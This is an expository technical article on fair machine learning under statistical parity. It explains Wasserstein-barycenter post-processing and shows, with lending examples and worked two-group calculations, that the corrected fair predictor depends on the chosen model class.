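# Why post-processing fairness constraints make optimal fair learning depend on the chosen model class

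## Prediction, fairness constraints and model classes

A fairness constraint is a condition on how a model's predictions may relate to a characteristic such as race or sex. A common one requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If a learning method could return any function, the data alone would determine the most accurate predictor that meets this condition. Real methods search a limited set of functions, called the model class, and the fair predictor they reach depends on that set, so no single correction of the outputs can be fixed in advance for every model. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2023) gives this dependence as a reason for moving the fairness step from the outputs to the training data.

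Suppose a lender's compliance office must decide how to equalise credit scores across two racial groups before the analysts choose a scoring model. The office could specify a fixed correction, such as 40 extra points for every applicant from one group. But the right correction depends on the gap between the two groups' scores, and a linear formula and a neural network can produce different gaps even when both learn from the same loan records.

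American lenders split the work similarly. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Many described a firewall in which one team builds the model without access to demographic data and a second team, which has the data, tests it. One engineer recalled that after a bad result the builders "would just be told to change the model", without seeing the analysis. A few firms search thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest within a performance tolerance of one or two per cent, so a fairness step may have to work with many different models.

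### Predictors and model classes

X denotes the inputs that describe a person, such as income, debts and length of credit history. Y is the outcome to predict, here 1 if the person repays a loan and 0 if not, and Z is the sensitive attribute, the group membership on which predictions should not depend. A predictor f maps X and Z to a number, f(X,Z). *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) calls predictors "aware" if they may use Z and "unaware" if they may not. The notation f(X,Z) covers both, since f need not depend on Z.

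Squared loss measures a predictor's error as the average of (Y − f(X,Z))² over the population. If eight of ten applicants with the same inputs and group repay, predicting 1 for all ten gives an average squared error of 0.2. Predicting their average outcome, 0.8, lowers the error to 0.16, the lowest any single number can achieve. The average is the best prediction for every other combination of inputs and group too. If the predictor may be any function, the most accurate one therefore returns the average outcome Y among people with inputs X in group Z, called the conditional expectation and written E(Y|X,Z). In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan compare it to a "statistical lookup table" with one entry for each setting of the inputs.

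No lender can fill in that table by counting, because thirty yes-or-no inputs give more than a billion cells, nearly all of them empty in any real set of loan records. A learning method therefore searches only a model class F, the set of functions it can return. A very small class contains only the group averages, which give everyone in a group the same prediction whatever their income. Linear models add up the inputs with fixed weights. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions and predicts the average outcome in each resulting box. Large enough neural networks can approximate almost any function, which is why Xu and Strohmer state their basic fairness problem over all functions of X and Z with finite average square.

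The choice of model class changes predictions even in a small example. Imagine three income levels with equal numbers of people, where 50 per cent of the lowest level repay and 90 per cent of each of the other two. A tree with a single split predicts these rates exactly, while the best-fitting straight line predicts roughly 0.57, 0.77 and 0.97. Choosing the line over the tree lowers middle earners' scores by about 13 percentage points. If one racial group has a larger share of middle earners than another, this choice also changes the gap between the groups' average scores, before any fairness step is taken.

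### Statistical parity and equalized odds

A predictor satisfies statistical parity, or demographic parity, if f(X,Z) is independent of Z, so that a person's prediction reveals nothing about their group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates. For a score, the whole distribution must be the same in every group, as Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) spell out for regression in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.8, while half of another group scores 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Both groups average 0.8, but a lender that approves everyone above 0.9 would approve nobody from the first group and half of the second. When the full distributions match, any single cut-off for all applicants produces equal approval rates.

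Exact parity is strict, but there are looser versions. One requires the approval rate in each group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate in any other, a figure that some authors connect with American disparate-impact law. Wang and colleagues instead limit the distance between the groups' distributions and let the user choose the limit, on the grounds that exact parity can reduce accuracy too much.

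*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of Z among people with the same true outcome Y. In lending, this means that people who will repay must be approved at the same rate in every group, and so must people who will default, though the two rates can differ.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

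Hardt and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of removing Z from the inputs, which they call "fairness through unawareness", because a model can usually predict Z from the other inputs.

Suppose a town has two groups of equal size. Four fifths of group A live in the north, and four fifths of group B live in the south. Northern residents repay 90 per cent of the time and southern residents 70 per cent, whatever their group. A model that uses only the neighbourhood predicts 0.9 for the north and 0.7 for the south, so its average prediction is 0.86 for group A and 0.74 for group B. The model does not use Z, and this gap of 12 percentage points arises only because the groups live in different places. Adding Z as an input would not change the predictions, since both groups repay at the same rate within each neighbourhood.

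Neighbourhood is an easy proxy to spot. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lending company Upstart, adds surnames and occupations as examples. It distinguishes simple proxies, which are single inputs linked to the attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of inputs that together reveal it. A routine check can miss even a simple proxy. For example, a yes-or-no input might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only a few people inside it. Its overall correlation with group membership may be low, but a "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can treat those few people differently.

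Complex proxies are harder still. The chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website is very weak evidence of a person's sex but a long list of visits is much stronger evidence. In a stylised version, suppose that each input follows a normal distribution in both of two equally large groups, with means a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the inputs are independent within each group. The best guess of group membership from one input is right about 54 per cent of the time. With 100 inputs the figure is 84 per cent, and with 400 it is almost 98 per cent.

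This is a problem for current lending practice. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about reducing disparities said their main method was "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model, check the disparity again, and move on to the next input. When hundreds of inputs each carry a little information about race, dropping any one barely changes the predictions, and dropping them all would leave little to predict repayment with. Sometimes the protected attribute also belongs in the model. For example, the right medication sometimes depends on race through underlying causal factors, and forcing treatment to be uncorrelated with race can then harm the patient.

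In law, disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of the protected characteristic itself, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking procedure produces unequal results without sufficient justification. Xu and Strohmer note that excluding Z addresses disparate treatment but leaves disparate impact in both the data and the predictions. Excluding Z may not fully address even disparate treatment, since Sharma points out that a model using strong proxies may still be charged with it.

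### Three places to intervene

If deletion does not produce parity, developers have to impose it, which they can do at three stages of building a model.

The first is the data. Reweighing, a method that *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) cites as an example, gives each training record a weight. If one group has unusually few recorded repayers, its repayers get more weight and the other group's repayers get less, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted records the analysts train on. Other methods in this family change the inputs or the target instead.

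Fairness can also be enforced during training. Exponentiated gradient reduction turns the fair learning problem into a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which different errors have different weights. The weights change from round to round to push the classifier towards the fairness condition.

Finally, post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its output. Hardt and colleagues do this with a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with a random element. To achieve parity, a lender that wants to approve 30 per cent of applicants finds the score that 30 per cent of each group's members exceed, and approves everyone above their own group's cut-off. If the output is a score and the decision comes later, the correction has to move each group's whole score distribution to a common one. For the best predictor over all functions, that common distribution is an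 average of the groups' distributions called the Wasserstein barycenter.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) compares fairness methods applied before, during and after training. Pre-processing changes the data and leaves the choice of model open, but it may destroy legitimate predictive patterns. Training-time methods usually balance accuracy and fairness best, but they work only with particular kinds of model. Post-processing needs no retraining, so it suits systems already in operation, though it may make their predictions worse. Programmers seem to favour pre-processing. Of the GitHub projects surveyed in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9 per cent used some form of it and 17.2 per cent used post-processing.

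Post-processing is model-agnostic in the sense that a team can apply the procedure to any fitted model. However, the group-specific cut-offs it produces depend on that model's scores, so the team cannot set them before the model exists, and a different model will generally need different ones.

Group-specific cut-offs are also hard to use in practice because the lender must know each applicant's group. Many lenders are reluctant to collect data on race, so they infer it from surname and address for testing. An inferred attribute is an unreliable basis for a parity guarantee. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* gives counterexamples in which predictions are independent of the most likely group, as estimated from the inputs, but still depend on the true group. Many firms also take the ban on disparate treatment to mean that they must keep protected characteristics out of model development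 altogether, and setting a different cut-off for each race uses those characteristics explicitly.

### A contested criterion

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to parity from earlier work. First, a lender could choose applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, and the approval rates would still match. This can happen without ill will if the training data contain few people from the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor (one that returns each person's actual outcome), although equalized odds allows it.

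Xu and Strohmer's answer is to look for the most accurate predictor among those that satisfy parity. This rules out careless selection, because careless selection reduces accuracy. In their example of university admissions, with a test score as the only qualification, the best fair model admits the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group. This seems a good answer to the first objection as long as the model has enough data to rank both groups well, but in the troublesome case that data is missing. It is a weaker answer to the second objection, because the loss of accuracy may still be large even though it is no greater than parity requires. A lender normally cannot avoid choosing between parity and equalized odds by adopting both. With a yes-or-no outcome, the two conditions conflict whenever repayment rates differ between groups and the score is at all predictive of repayment.

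The legal standing of outcome-based tests is also unsettled, at least in the United States. A federal rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Black and colleagues observe that the rule does not settle what the Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Two organisations challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

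Xu and Strohmer write for practitioners who have already decided that parity suits their application, and do not claim that it suits every application. These practitioners need to find the predictor with the smallest squared loss among those whose outputs are independent of Z, and to work out how much the answer depends on F.

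## The best fair predictor when every function is allowed

When F contains every function of X and Z, the search for the most accurate fair predictor has an explicit solution. The task is to minimise

E[(Y − f(X,Z))²], subject to f(X,Z) being independent of Z,

where E denotes the average over the population and f ranges over all functions with a finite average square. Without the independence condition the answer would be E(Y|X,Z), written m(X,Z) from here on. The fair answer also starts from m, and moves every group's predictions to the Wasserstein barycenter while changing them as little as possible. Defining the barycenter and measuring the change takes two ideas from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost.

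### Distances and averages of distributions

In Xu and Strohmer's example, group A has two members, with scores 1 and 4, and group B has two, with scores 2 and 3. We can measure how far apart the groups are by pairing each member of A with a member of B and averaging the squared differences in score. Pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 3 gives an average of 1, while pairing 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 gives 4. The Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, is the square root of the smallest average over all pairings, so here it equals 1. The same definition works for continuous distributions, where a pairing may also split the people with one score among several scores in the other group.

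When the values are single numbers, the pairing with the smallest total squared difference matches them by rank. Suppose a < b in one group and c < d in the other. Replacing the pairs (a,c) and (b,d) with (a,d) and (b,c) raises the total squared difference by 2(b − a)(d − c), which is positive. Any pairing that violates rank order can therefore be improved by swapping two partners.

This gives a simple formula. A distribution's quantile function Q takes a rank u between 0 and 1 and returns the value that a share u of the population does not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median. For two distributions μ and ν,

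W₂²(μ,ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u))² du.

In words, compare the two medians, the two tenth percentiles and so on through all the ranks, and average the squared gaps.

If group z makes up a share p_z of the population and its distribution is μ_z, the Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,ν). The quantile formula lets us choose ν one rank at a time. At rank u, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the groups' values Q_z(u) is their weighted average, so the barycenter has the quantile function

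Q̄(u) = Σ p_z Q_z(u).

An average of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing, so Q̄ is a quantile function. If A and B are equally large, their barycenter puts half its weight on 1.5 and half on 3.5. Pooling the two groups would instead give the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.

### The optimal fair predictor and its proof

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found the solution independently in 2020. Xu and Strohmer's Lemma 3.1 also covers outcomes with several components and continuous sensitive attributes, such as age. The argument is easiest to follow when the outcome is a single number and the number of groups is finite.

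Let μ_z be the distribution of m(X,Z) in group z, let μ̄ be the barycenter of these distributions, and let F_z(v) be the share of group z for whom m is at most v. The lemma identifies the overall fair optimum as

f*(x,z) = Q̄(F_z(m(x,z))),

with squared error

E[(Y − m)²] + Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,μ̄).

So the rule finds a person's rank within their own group and returns the barycenter's value at that rank.

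The proof starts by separating out the error that no predictor can avoid. For any f, write Y − f as (Y − m) + (m − f) and square it. Among people who share the same X and Z, m − f is a constant and Y − m averages zero, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²].

Mathematicians call this an orthogonal decomposition, and it is Pythagoras' theorem applied to random variables. Only E[(m − f)²] depends on f. It measures how far f departs from the best unconstrained predictor, and it splits by group:

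E[(m − f)²] = Σ p_z E[(m − f)² | Z = z].

Now look inside one group. Each member has two numbers, m and f, and these two numbers form a pairing between μ_z and the distribution of f in that group, ν_z. Since W₂² is the smallest average squared difference over all pairings, this particular pairing cannot beat it:

E[(m − f)² | Z = z] ≥ W₂²(μ_z,ν_z).

If f is fair, meaning independent of Z, then every group has the same output distribution ν, and the total departure from m is at least Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,ν). By the definition of the barycenter, this is at least Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,μ̄). So no fair predictor can have a smaller error than the lemma gives.

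f* reaches this bound if each μ_z has a density. The ranks F_z(m) are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 within group z, so applying Q̄ to them produces exactly the distribution μ̄. This happens in every group, so f* is fair. Because f* pairs each value of m with the barycenter value of equal rank, the average squared change from m to f* in group z is exactly W₂²(μ_z,μ̄). Xu and Strohmer add that f* is the only solution, apart from differences on a set of people with probability zero, because both the barycenter and the optimal map to it are unique.

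The error of the best fair predictor thus has two parts. The prediction loss, E[(Y − m)²], arises because people with the same inputs in the same group have different outcomes. The independence loss, Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,μ̄), is the error added by requiring parity, and it is zero only if m already satisfies parity.

### Conditions and interpretation

The lemma assumes that each μ_z has a finite second moment (a finite average square), which keeps the distances finite. It also assumes that each μ_z has a density, which rules out ties, where many members of a group share exactly the same value of m. Suppose everyone in one group has m = 0.5, while in an equally large group half have 0 and half have 1. The barycenter puts half its weight on 0.25 and half on 0.75, but no function of m and Z can send half of the tied group to each value. Le Gouic and colleagues handle this case with a randomised predictor,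 which in effect tosses a coin for each tied person. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a very small amount of random noise to each prediction. Ties are common in lending, where many inputs are yes-or-no answers.

In lending, m is a probability of repayment and f* is a fair score. The lemma does not cover predictors that must output 0 or 1. Le Gouic and colleagues point out that in that case their result helps only with the scores, before anyone applies a cut-off.

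Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. Suppose a minority group makes up a quarter of the candidates. A minority candidate at the 70th percentile of their group has a predicted market salary of $40,000, and a majority candidate at the same percentile of theirs has one of $48,000. The fair prediction for both is 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 48,000 = $46,000. Chzhen and colleagues note that this pair now costs the employer $92,000 instead of $88,000. The total payroll does not rise, because there are three majority candidates for each minority candidate, and one gain of $6,000 offsets three losses of $2,000. In general, f* has the same population average as m.

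The rule never reverses the order of two people in the same group. But it can give different scores to people in different groups who have the same expected outcome, because it scores people only by their rank within their own group. Anyone who thinks equal expected outcomes should mean equal scores will object to this, and the lemma doesn't address the objection because it assumes parity.

### An example with two groups

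Take two groups of equal size, and let X be uniform on [0,1] in both. Without noise, Y = X in group 0 and Y = X² in group 1. The unconstrained optimum m predicts every outcome perfectly, so its prediction loss is zero. But it violates parity, since its predictions are lower for group 1 than for group 0 at every rank strictly between 0 and 1.

Since X is uniform and both outcomes increase with it, a person with input x has rank x in either group. The quantile functions are Q₀(u) = u and Q₁(u) = u², and the barycenter has Q̄(u) = (u + u²)/2. The overall fair optimum is therefore

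f*(x,z) = (x + x²)/2

for everyone. A person with x = 0.5 has an outcome of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, and receives a prediction of 0.375 in both.

In each group the prediction misses the outcome by (x − x²)/2, so the independence loss is

¼ ∫₀¹ (x − x²)² dx = ¼ (1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5) = 1/120.

Other fair predictors do worse. Predicting x for everyone also satisfies parity, because X has the same distribution in both groups, but its squared error is 1/60, twice that of the best fair predictor. The best constant prediction, 5/12, has a squared error of 67/720, about 11 times that of the best fair predictor.

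In the example, the rule also gives different predictions to people with equal outcomes. A member of group 0 with x = 0.25 and a member of group 1 with x = 0.5 both have an outcome of 0.25, but their fair predictions are about 0.16 and 0.375.

In this example, the formula (x + x²)/2 does not involve Z and equals E(Y|X), which a learner without access to Z would find. This happens because X is independent of Z and both outcomes rise with x. When the groups' inputs differ, as in the town with two neighbourhoods, dropping Z does not produce parity.

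### Trading accuracy against disparity

Much of the proof still works for conditions looser than exact parity, because the transport bound holds for any predictor. Le Gouic and colleagues use this to extend the result to every fairness condition that depends only on the groups' output distributions. For each such condition, the smallest possible increase in squared error is the smallest value of Σ p_z W₂²(μ_z,ν_z) among the output distributions the condition permits. These conditions include a limit on how far the groups' average predictions may differ, but not equalized odds, which also depends on the true outcomes.

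Xu and Strohmer work out the whole trade-off for one measure of disparity. Draw two people at random, take the squared W₂ distance between the prediction distributions of their groups, average over all draws, and take the square root. Call the result D. Let L be the root-mean-square difference between f and m, and let V be the value of L for f*, so that V² is the independence loss. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every predictor satisfies

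V ≤ L + D/√2,

and that equality holds only for the predictors (1 − t)m + t f*, with t between 0 and 1. These blends move each person's prediction a fraction t of the way from m to f*. They have L = tV and D = √2(1 − t)V, so plotting L against D gives a straight line. This line is the Pareto frontier of their title, the set of predictors that cannot become more accurate without becoming more unequal.

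The proof mainly uses the triangle inequality. For any f, moving its outputs to the barycenter of its own group distributions gives a fair predictor, so the new predictor's root-mean-square distance from m is at least V. That distance is also at most L plus the distance the outputs moved. The outputs move by D/√2, for the same reason that the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance.

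This last step is valid when predictions are single numbers. Xu and Strohmer also assert it for outcomes with several components, but there it can fail with three or more groups, because the best pairings between A and B, B and C, and A and C may be inconsistent with one another. D/√2 can then be smaller than the distance moved. The straight-line result is therefore safest when limited to single scores.

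The line is also straight only for root-mean-square error. The added squared error is t²V², so the first reductions in disparity add little error. In the two-group example, halving D means predicting (3x + x²)/4 in group 0 and (x + 3x²)/4 in group 1. This adds 1/480 to the squared error, a quarter of what full parity adds.

### Bounding the gap between every pair of groups

An average over random pairs of people gives small groups little weight. If one group is 2 per cent of the population and the other 98 per cent, D is only about a fifth of the distance between them. Wang and colleagues instead require the distance between every pair of groups to be at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses. They contrast this fixed tolerance with an earlier approach by Chzhen and Schreuder (2022), which measures improvement relative to the disparity of the unconstrained predictor.

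With two groups and squared loss, they obtain explicit solutions. Write the gap between the groups at rank u as Δ(u) = Q₀(u) − Q₁(u). The squared error that the adjustment adds splits into one term for changes to the weighted average of the two quantile functions and another for changes to the gap. Changing the average adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution leaves the average alone and reduces only the gap. How it reduces the gap depends on the distance that the tolerance limits:

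- W₁ is the average absolute gap across ranks. The solution subtracts a fixed amount from every gap and sets the smaller ones to zero, an operation called soft-thresholding.
- W₂ is the root-mean-square gap. The solution shrinks all gaps by the same factor.
- W_∞ is the largest gap at any rank. The solution clips gaps that exceed ε and leaves the others unchanged.

In the two-group example the gap is u − u², which peaks at 0.25 for people in the middle of their group. The table gives the remaining gap at two ranks when the tolerance is half the original distance.

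| Distance halved | Gap at rank 0.1 (originally 0.09) | Gap at rank 0.5 (originally 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 | 0.157 |
| W₂ | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| W_∞ | 0.09 | 0.125 |

For two groups, the W₂ solution gives the same blends of m and f* as Xu and Strohmer's theorem. The W₁ solution is an awkward fairness policy because it closes the small gaps completely and leaves the largest gaps at the ranks where the groups already differed most. A lender worried about the worst-treated applicants would do better with W_∞, which guarantees that predictions for people of equal rank in different groups never differ by more than ε. With more than two groups or other losses, the solution usually requires numerical optimisation.

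### Other losses and narrower forms of parity

Squared loss is convenient but not required. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) replaces the squared distance in the barycenter problem with a cost derived from the chosen loss, and covers models for yes-or-no outcomes and counts. Optimal transport maps again turn the unconstrained predictions into fair ones.

Parity may also matter for only part of the population. A hospital that sends its highest-risk patients to intensive monitoring has little reason to equalise the scores of everyone else. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires the groups' distributions to agree only above a threshold α, and fixes the share p of each group that falls at or below it. People ranked above p in their group receive the larger of α and the average of the groups' quantiles. Everyone else keeps their original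 prediction, capped at α.

In the two-group example, take p = 0.8 and α = 0.72. The top fifth of each group receives (x + x²)/2. In group 0, predictions for people with x between 0.72 and 0.8 drop to 0.72, and all other predictions stay as they were. This adds about 0.0006 to the squared error, roughly a fifteenth of what full parity adds. The increase is much smaller because most people's predictions do not change, but parity is guaranteed only for decisions made at or above the threshold. If the hospital later expands the programme and lowers its cut-off, parity may fail.

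In this version, no best predictor exists if α is higher than the average of the groups' quantiles at rank p. The people just above rank p should receive a prediction as close to α as possible, but a prediction of exactly α counts as below the threshold. Le Nhat and colleagues therefore set these predictions slightly above α, close enough to make the loss in accuracy as small as they like.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, apply the same rank-and-average formula to a causal notion of fairness. They want a student's predicted grade to have the same distribution whichever group the student belongs to, with underlying ability held constant. Under their causal model, this amounts to statistical parity among students of equal ability, so they apply the formula separately at each level of ability. The approach requires that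 ability can be recovered from the observed data, which is a strong assumption when coursework reflects systemic bias, as it does in their example.

### What the solution presupposes

The model class F does not appear in the formula for f*. The joint distribution of X, Y and Z determines m, the group shares and the distribution of m in each group, and therefore the barycenter.

However, computing f* requires E(Y|X,Z), which is why Xu and Strohmer call the formula a post-processing characterisation. Chzhen and colleagues observe that a lender can estimate the ranks and quantiles from records without outcomes, but only once it has an estimate of m. In practice, that estimate is the best fit that a learning method finds within F.

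## How restricting the model class changes the fair optimum

An analyst who doesn't know m = E(Y|X,Z) and must work within a model class F can either correct the outputs of the best fit in F or search F for a model that is already fair. Neither method is guaranteed to reach f*, and the two can produce different predictors.

### Three optimisation problems

There are three problems to keep apart:

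- The **overall fair optimum**, f*, minimises E[(Y − f)²] over all functions f of X and Z whose predictions are independent of Z.
- The **corrected model** starts from f′, the member of F with the smallest E[(Y − f)²] and no fairness condition. It is the function g that minimises E[(f′ − g)²] among all functions of X and Z whose predictions are independent of Z.
- The **in-class fair optimum** minimises E[(Y − f)²] over only those members of F whose predictions are independent of Z.

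Xu and Strohmer get from the overall fair optimum to the corrected model by a substitution. Leaving aside the error that no predictor can avoid, f* is the fair function closest to m. The analyst estimates m by training a model, which is their equation (7): minimise E[(Y − f)²] over f in F. Their equation (8) then puts the result, f′, where m used to be: minimise E[(f′ − f)²] over all fair f. The class F does not appear in equation (8), but f′ depends on it. The barycenter argument works for f′ just as it did for m, and (if f′ has no ties) the solution is

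g(x,z) = Q̄′(F′_z(f′(x,z))),

where F′_z and Q̄′ are the within-group rank and the barycenter's quantile function, now computed from f′. The model class therefore affects both a person's rank and the score attached to that rank. This is what Xu and Strohmer mean when they call the application of their formula "model-dependent".

Equation (8) optimizes over all functions, so the corrected model need not belong to F. If a lender chose a linear formula because it is easy to explain, the corrected formula may no longer be linear.

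The in-class fair optimum avoids this problem but is harder to reach. The developer has to control the training procedure, which *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* describes as unrealistic in many settings, such as when the model is already in use. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* also notes that imposing parity on a finite sample usually makes the optimisation non-convex, so an algorithm may need approximations or get stuck at a poor solution.

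### When the solutions coincide

Since f* is the unique best fair predictor, the in-class fair optimum equals f* exactly when F contains f*. The corrected model equals f* whenever F contains m, because training then returns m. So all three solutions are the same if F contains both m and f*.

The corrected model can equal f* even when F doesn't contain m. This happens if f′ ranks the members of each group as m does and has the same average quantile function as m. In the earlier two-group example (X uniform on [0,1], Y = X in group 0 and Y = X² in group 1), the class of all functions of X alone doesn't contain m, but its best fit is already f*.

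A more useful case comes from Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed within each group, with means and covariances that may differ between groups, and that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs and Z plus noise. The predictions of m are then normal in each group, with some mean a_z and standard deviation s_z. Writing ā and s̄ for the population-weighted averages of these, the overall fair optimum is

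f*(x,z) = ā + s̄ (m(x,z) − a_z)/s_z.

The function f* standardises each person's prediction within their group, then rescales it so that every group has the same mean and spread, both averaged across groups. Within each group, f* is still a linear function of the inputs. A class that allows a separate linear function for each group therefore contains both m and f*, and the three solutions are the same.

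### The two-group example by model class

We now fit smaller classes to the two-group example and correct each fit to parity. If F allows a separate straight line for each group, the best fit is x in group 0 and x − 1/6 in group 1. These fits differ by 1/6 at every rank, so the correction lowers group 0's predictions by 1/12 and raises group 1's by the same amount, and everyone receives x − 1/12. If F allows only a constant for each group, the best fits are the group averages, 1/2 and 1/3, and the correction gives everyone 5/12.

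| Model class | Corrected model | Prediction at x = 0.9 | Mean squared distance from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | (x + x²)/2 | 0.855 | 0.0083 |
| A line per group | x − 1/12 | 0.817 | 0.0097 |
| Group averages | 5/12 | 0.417 | 0.0931 |

All three predictors satisfy parity, but with a cut-off of 0.85, the lender approves about 10 per cent of each group under the first, 7 per cent under the second and nobody under the third.

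In both restricted classes, the corrected model also happens to be the fair optimum within the class. This is true for the lines because X has the same distribution in both groups, so a fair pair of increasing lines must be a single shared line, and the best such line is x − 1/12.

Each distance is the sum of the error from fitting the class and the error from correcting the fit. In units of 1/720, these are 0 + 6 for all functions, 2 + 5 for the lines and 62 + 5 for the group averages. The correction adds less error in the two restricted classes, even though their final predictions are worse. A team that compared each model's error before and after correction would conclude that parity adds less error with group averages than with the exact predictor. That comparison omits the 62 units of error the lender added by choosing group averages.

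A further complication arises when F contains only decision trees with one split per group. In group 0 the best tree splits at x = 0.5 and predicts 0.25 or 0.75. In group 1 it splits near x = 0.64 and predicts about 0.14 or 0.68. The lower box contains half of group 0 but 64 per cent of group 1, so changing the predicted values cannot produce parity unless everyone gets the same value. The barycenter has three values, roughly 0.19, 0.44 and 0.72. To match it, the lender must give 0.44 to about 28 per cent of group 0's upper box and 0.72 to the rest of that box. Equation (8) does not determine who gets which value, since every choice is equally close to f′. Whatever the lender chooses, the corrected model is no longer a tree with one split per group.

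### A model-agnostic procedure with model-dependent results

Post-processing is a model-agnostic procedure. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, for example, lets the analyst fit each group with any standard algorithm, such as a random forest or a neural network, before combining the results. But a procedure can accept every model without having a model-independent design, which is one that someone could fix before knowing the model class and then use with every class.

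The two-group example shows what can go wrong when a lender applies one model class's correction to another. Suppose its compliance office works out the correction for the linear models (subtract 1/12 in group 0, add 1/12 in group 1) and writes it into policy. The analysts later switch to a flexible model that learns m exactly. Without any correction, a cut-off of 0.85 would approve 15 per cent of group 0 and 7.8 per cent of group 1. With the old correction, it approves 6.7 per cent of group 0 and 12.4 per cent of group 1. The disparity reverses because the flexible model's gap between the groups at rank u is u − u², not the linear models' constant 1/6.

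One could object that this is ordinary estimation error, and that f* is a fixed target, f′ is an imperfect estimate of m, and a better model brings the corrected predictions closer to f*. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) supports this view with a theorem about the smallest worst-case error a fair learner can achieve, measured as squared distance from f*. Under the theorem's assumptions, this error is at least as large as the worst-case error of ordinary regression without a fairness condition. It is also at most a constant times the sum of the ordinary regression error within each group, averaged over groups, and the error in estimating the transport maps that move each group to the barycenter. Fukuchi concludes that practitioners can focus on improving conventional regression and add the fairness step afterwards.

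This is good advice for a lender that has plenty of data and can use a flexible model, since both errors then shrink as records accumulate. It doesn't help a lender committed to a linear formula. In the two-group example, the fitted lines have a mean squared distance of 1/360 from m however many records the lender collects. The corrected model then converges to x − 1/12 rather than f*.

*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) separates the accuracy and fairness guarantees more explicitly, for a localised form of parity. Its bound on excess risk has two main parts. One is the average absolute distance between the fitted model and the true regression function, and the other comes from calibrating the correction with N unlabelled records and a grid of size K. The fairness violation disappears in the limit as long as K²/N goes to zero, a condition that does not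 involve the fitted model. A lender with a poor model can therefore achieve fairness by collecting more unlabelled records, but the model will remain inaccurate.

The analyst can sometimes reduce the dependence on F by using outcomes again at the correction stage. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* characterises the common quantile function as the one that minimises prediction error against the actual outcomes. In the two-group example, the fitted lines predict the wrong values in group 1 but rank everyone correctly. The best function of rank is (u + u²)/2, which recovers f* and again gives the person at x = 0.9 a prediction of 0.855. The choice of class still matters, but only through the ranking it produces. With group averages, the same step achieves nothing because everyone in a group is tied.

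### Linear models and the shape of the groups' distributions

A model class can contain the most accurate predictor but no useful fair one. Suppose X is uniform on [0,1] in group 0 and normal with the same mean and variance in group 1, and Y = X in both. F allows a separate line for each group, so it includes the perfect predictor, X itself. A line with nonzero slope gives uniform predictions in group 0 and normal predictions in group 1. The two groups' predictions can therefore have the same distribution, as fairness requires, only if both slopes are zero, so the only fair members of F predict the same constant for everyone.

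The in-class fair optimum here predicts 0.5 for everyone, and its mean squared distance from m is 1/12, or about 0.083, even though the groups hardly differ. Correcting m with the quantile formula gives a distance of only about 0.00095, nearly 90 times smaller. This correction makes a slight nonlinear adjustment to the scores within each group, which the linear class does not allow.

Xu and Strohmer face the same problem when they restrict the transport maps, instead of the predictor, to linear functions with an intercept. Such maps can only match distributions from the same location-scale family, which differ only in position and spread. They therefore relax parity to require only that the mean and covariance of the predictions be independent of Z. They argue that higher moments are very sensitive to noise in real data, and that the relaxed condition already prevents methods that use only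 means and covariances from detecting the group. In the uniform and normal example, the uncorrected predictor m meets the relaxed condition. But a cut-off of 1 would still approve nobody from the uniform group and about 4 per cent of the normal group, so a lender that selects from the extremes should check the full distributions.

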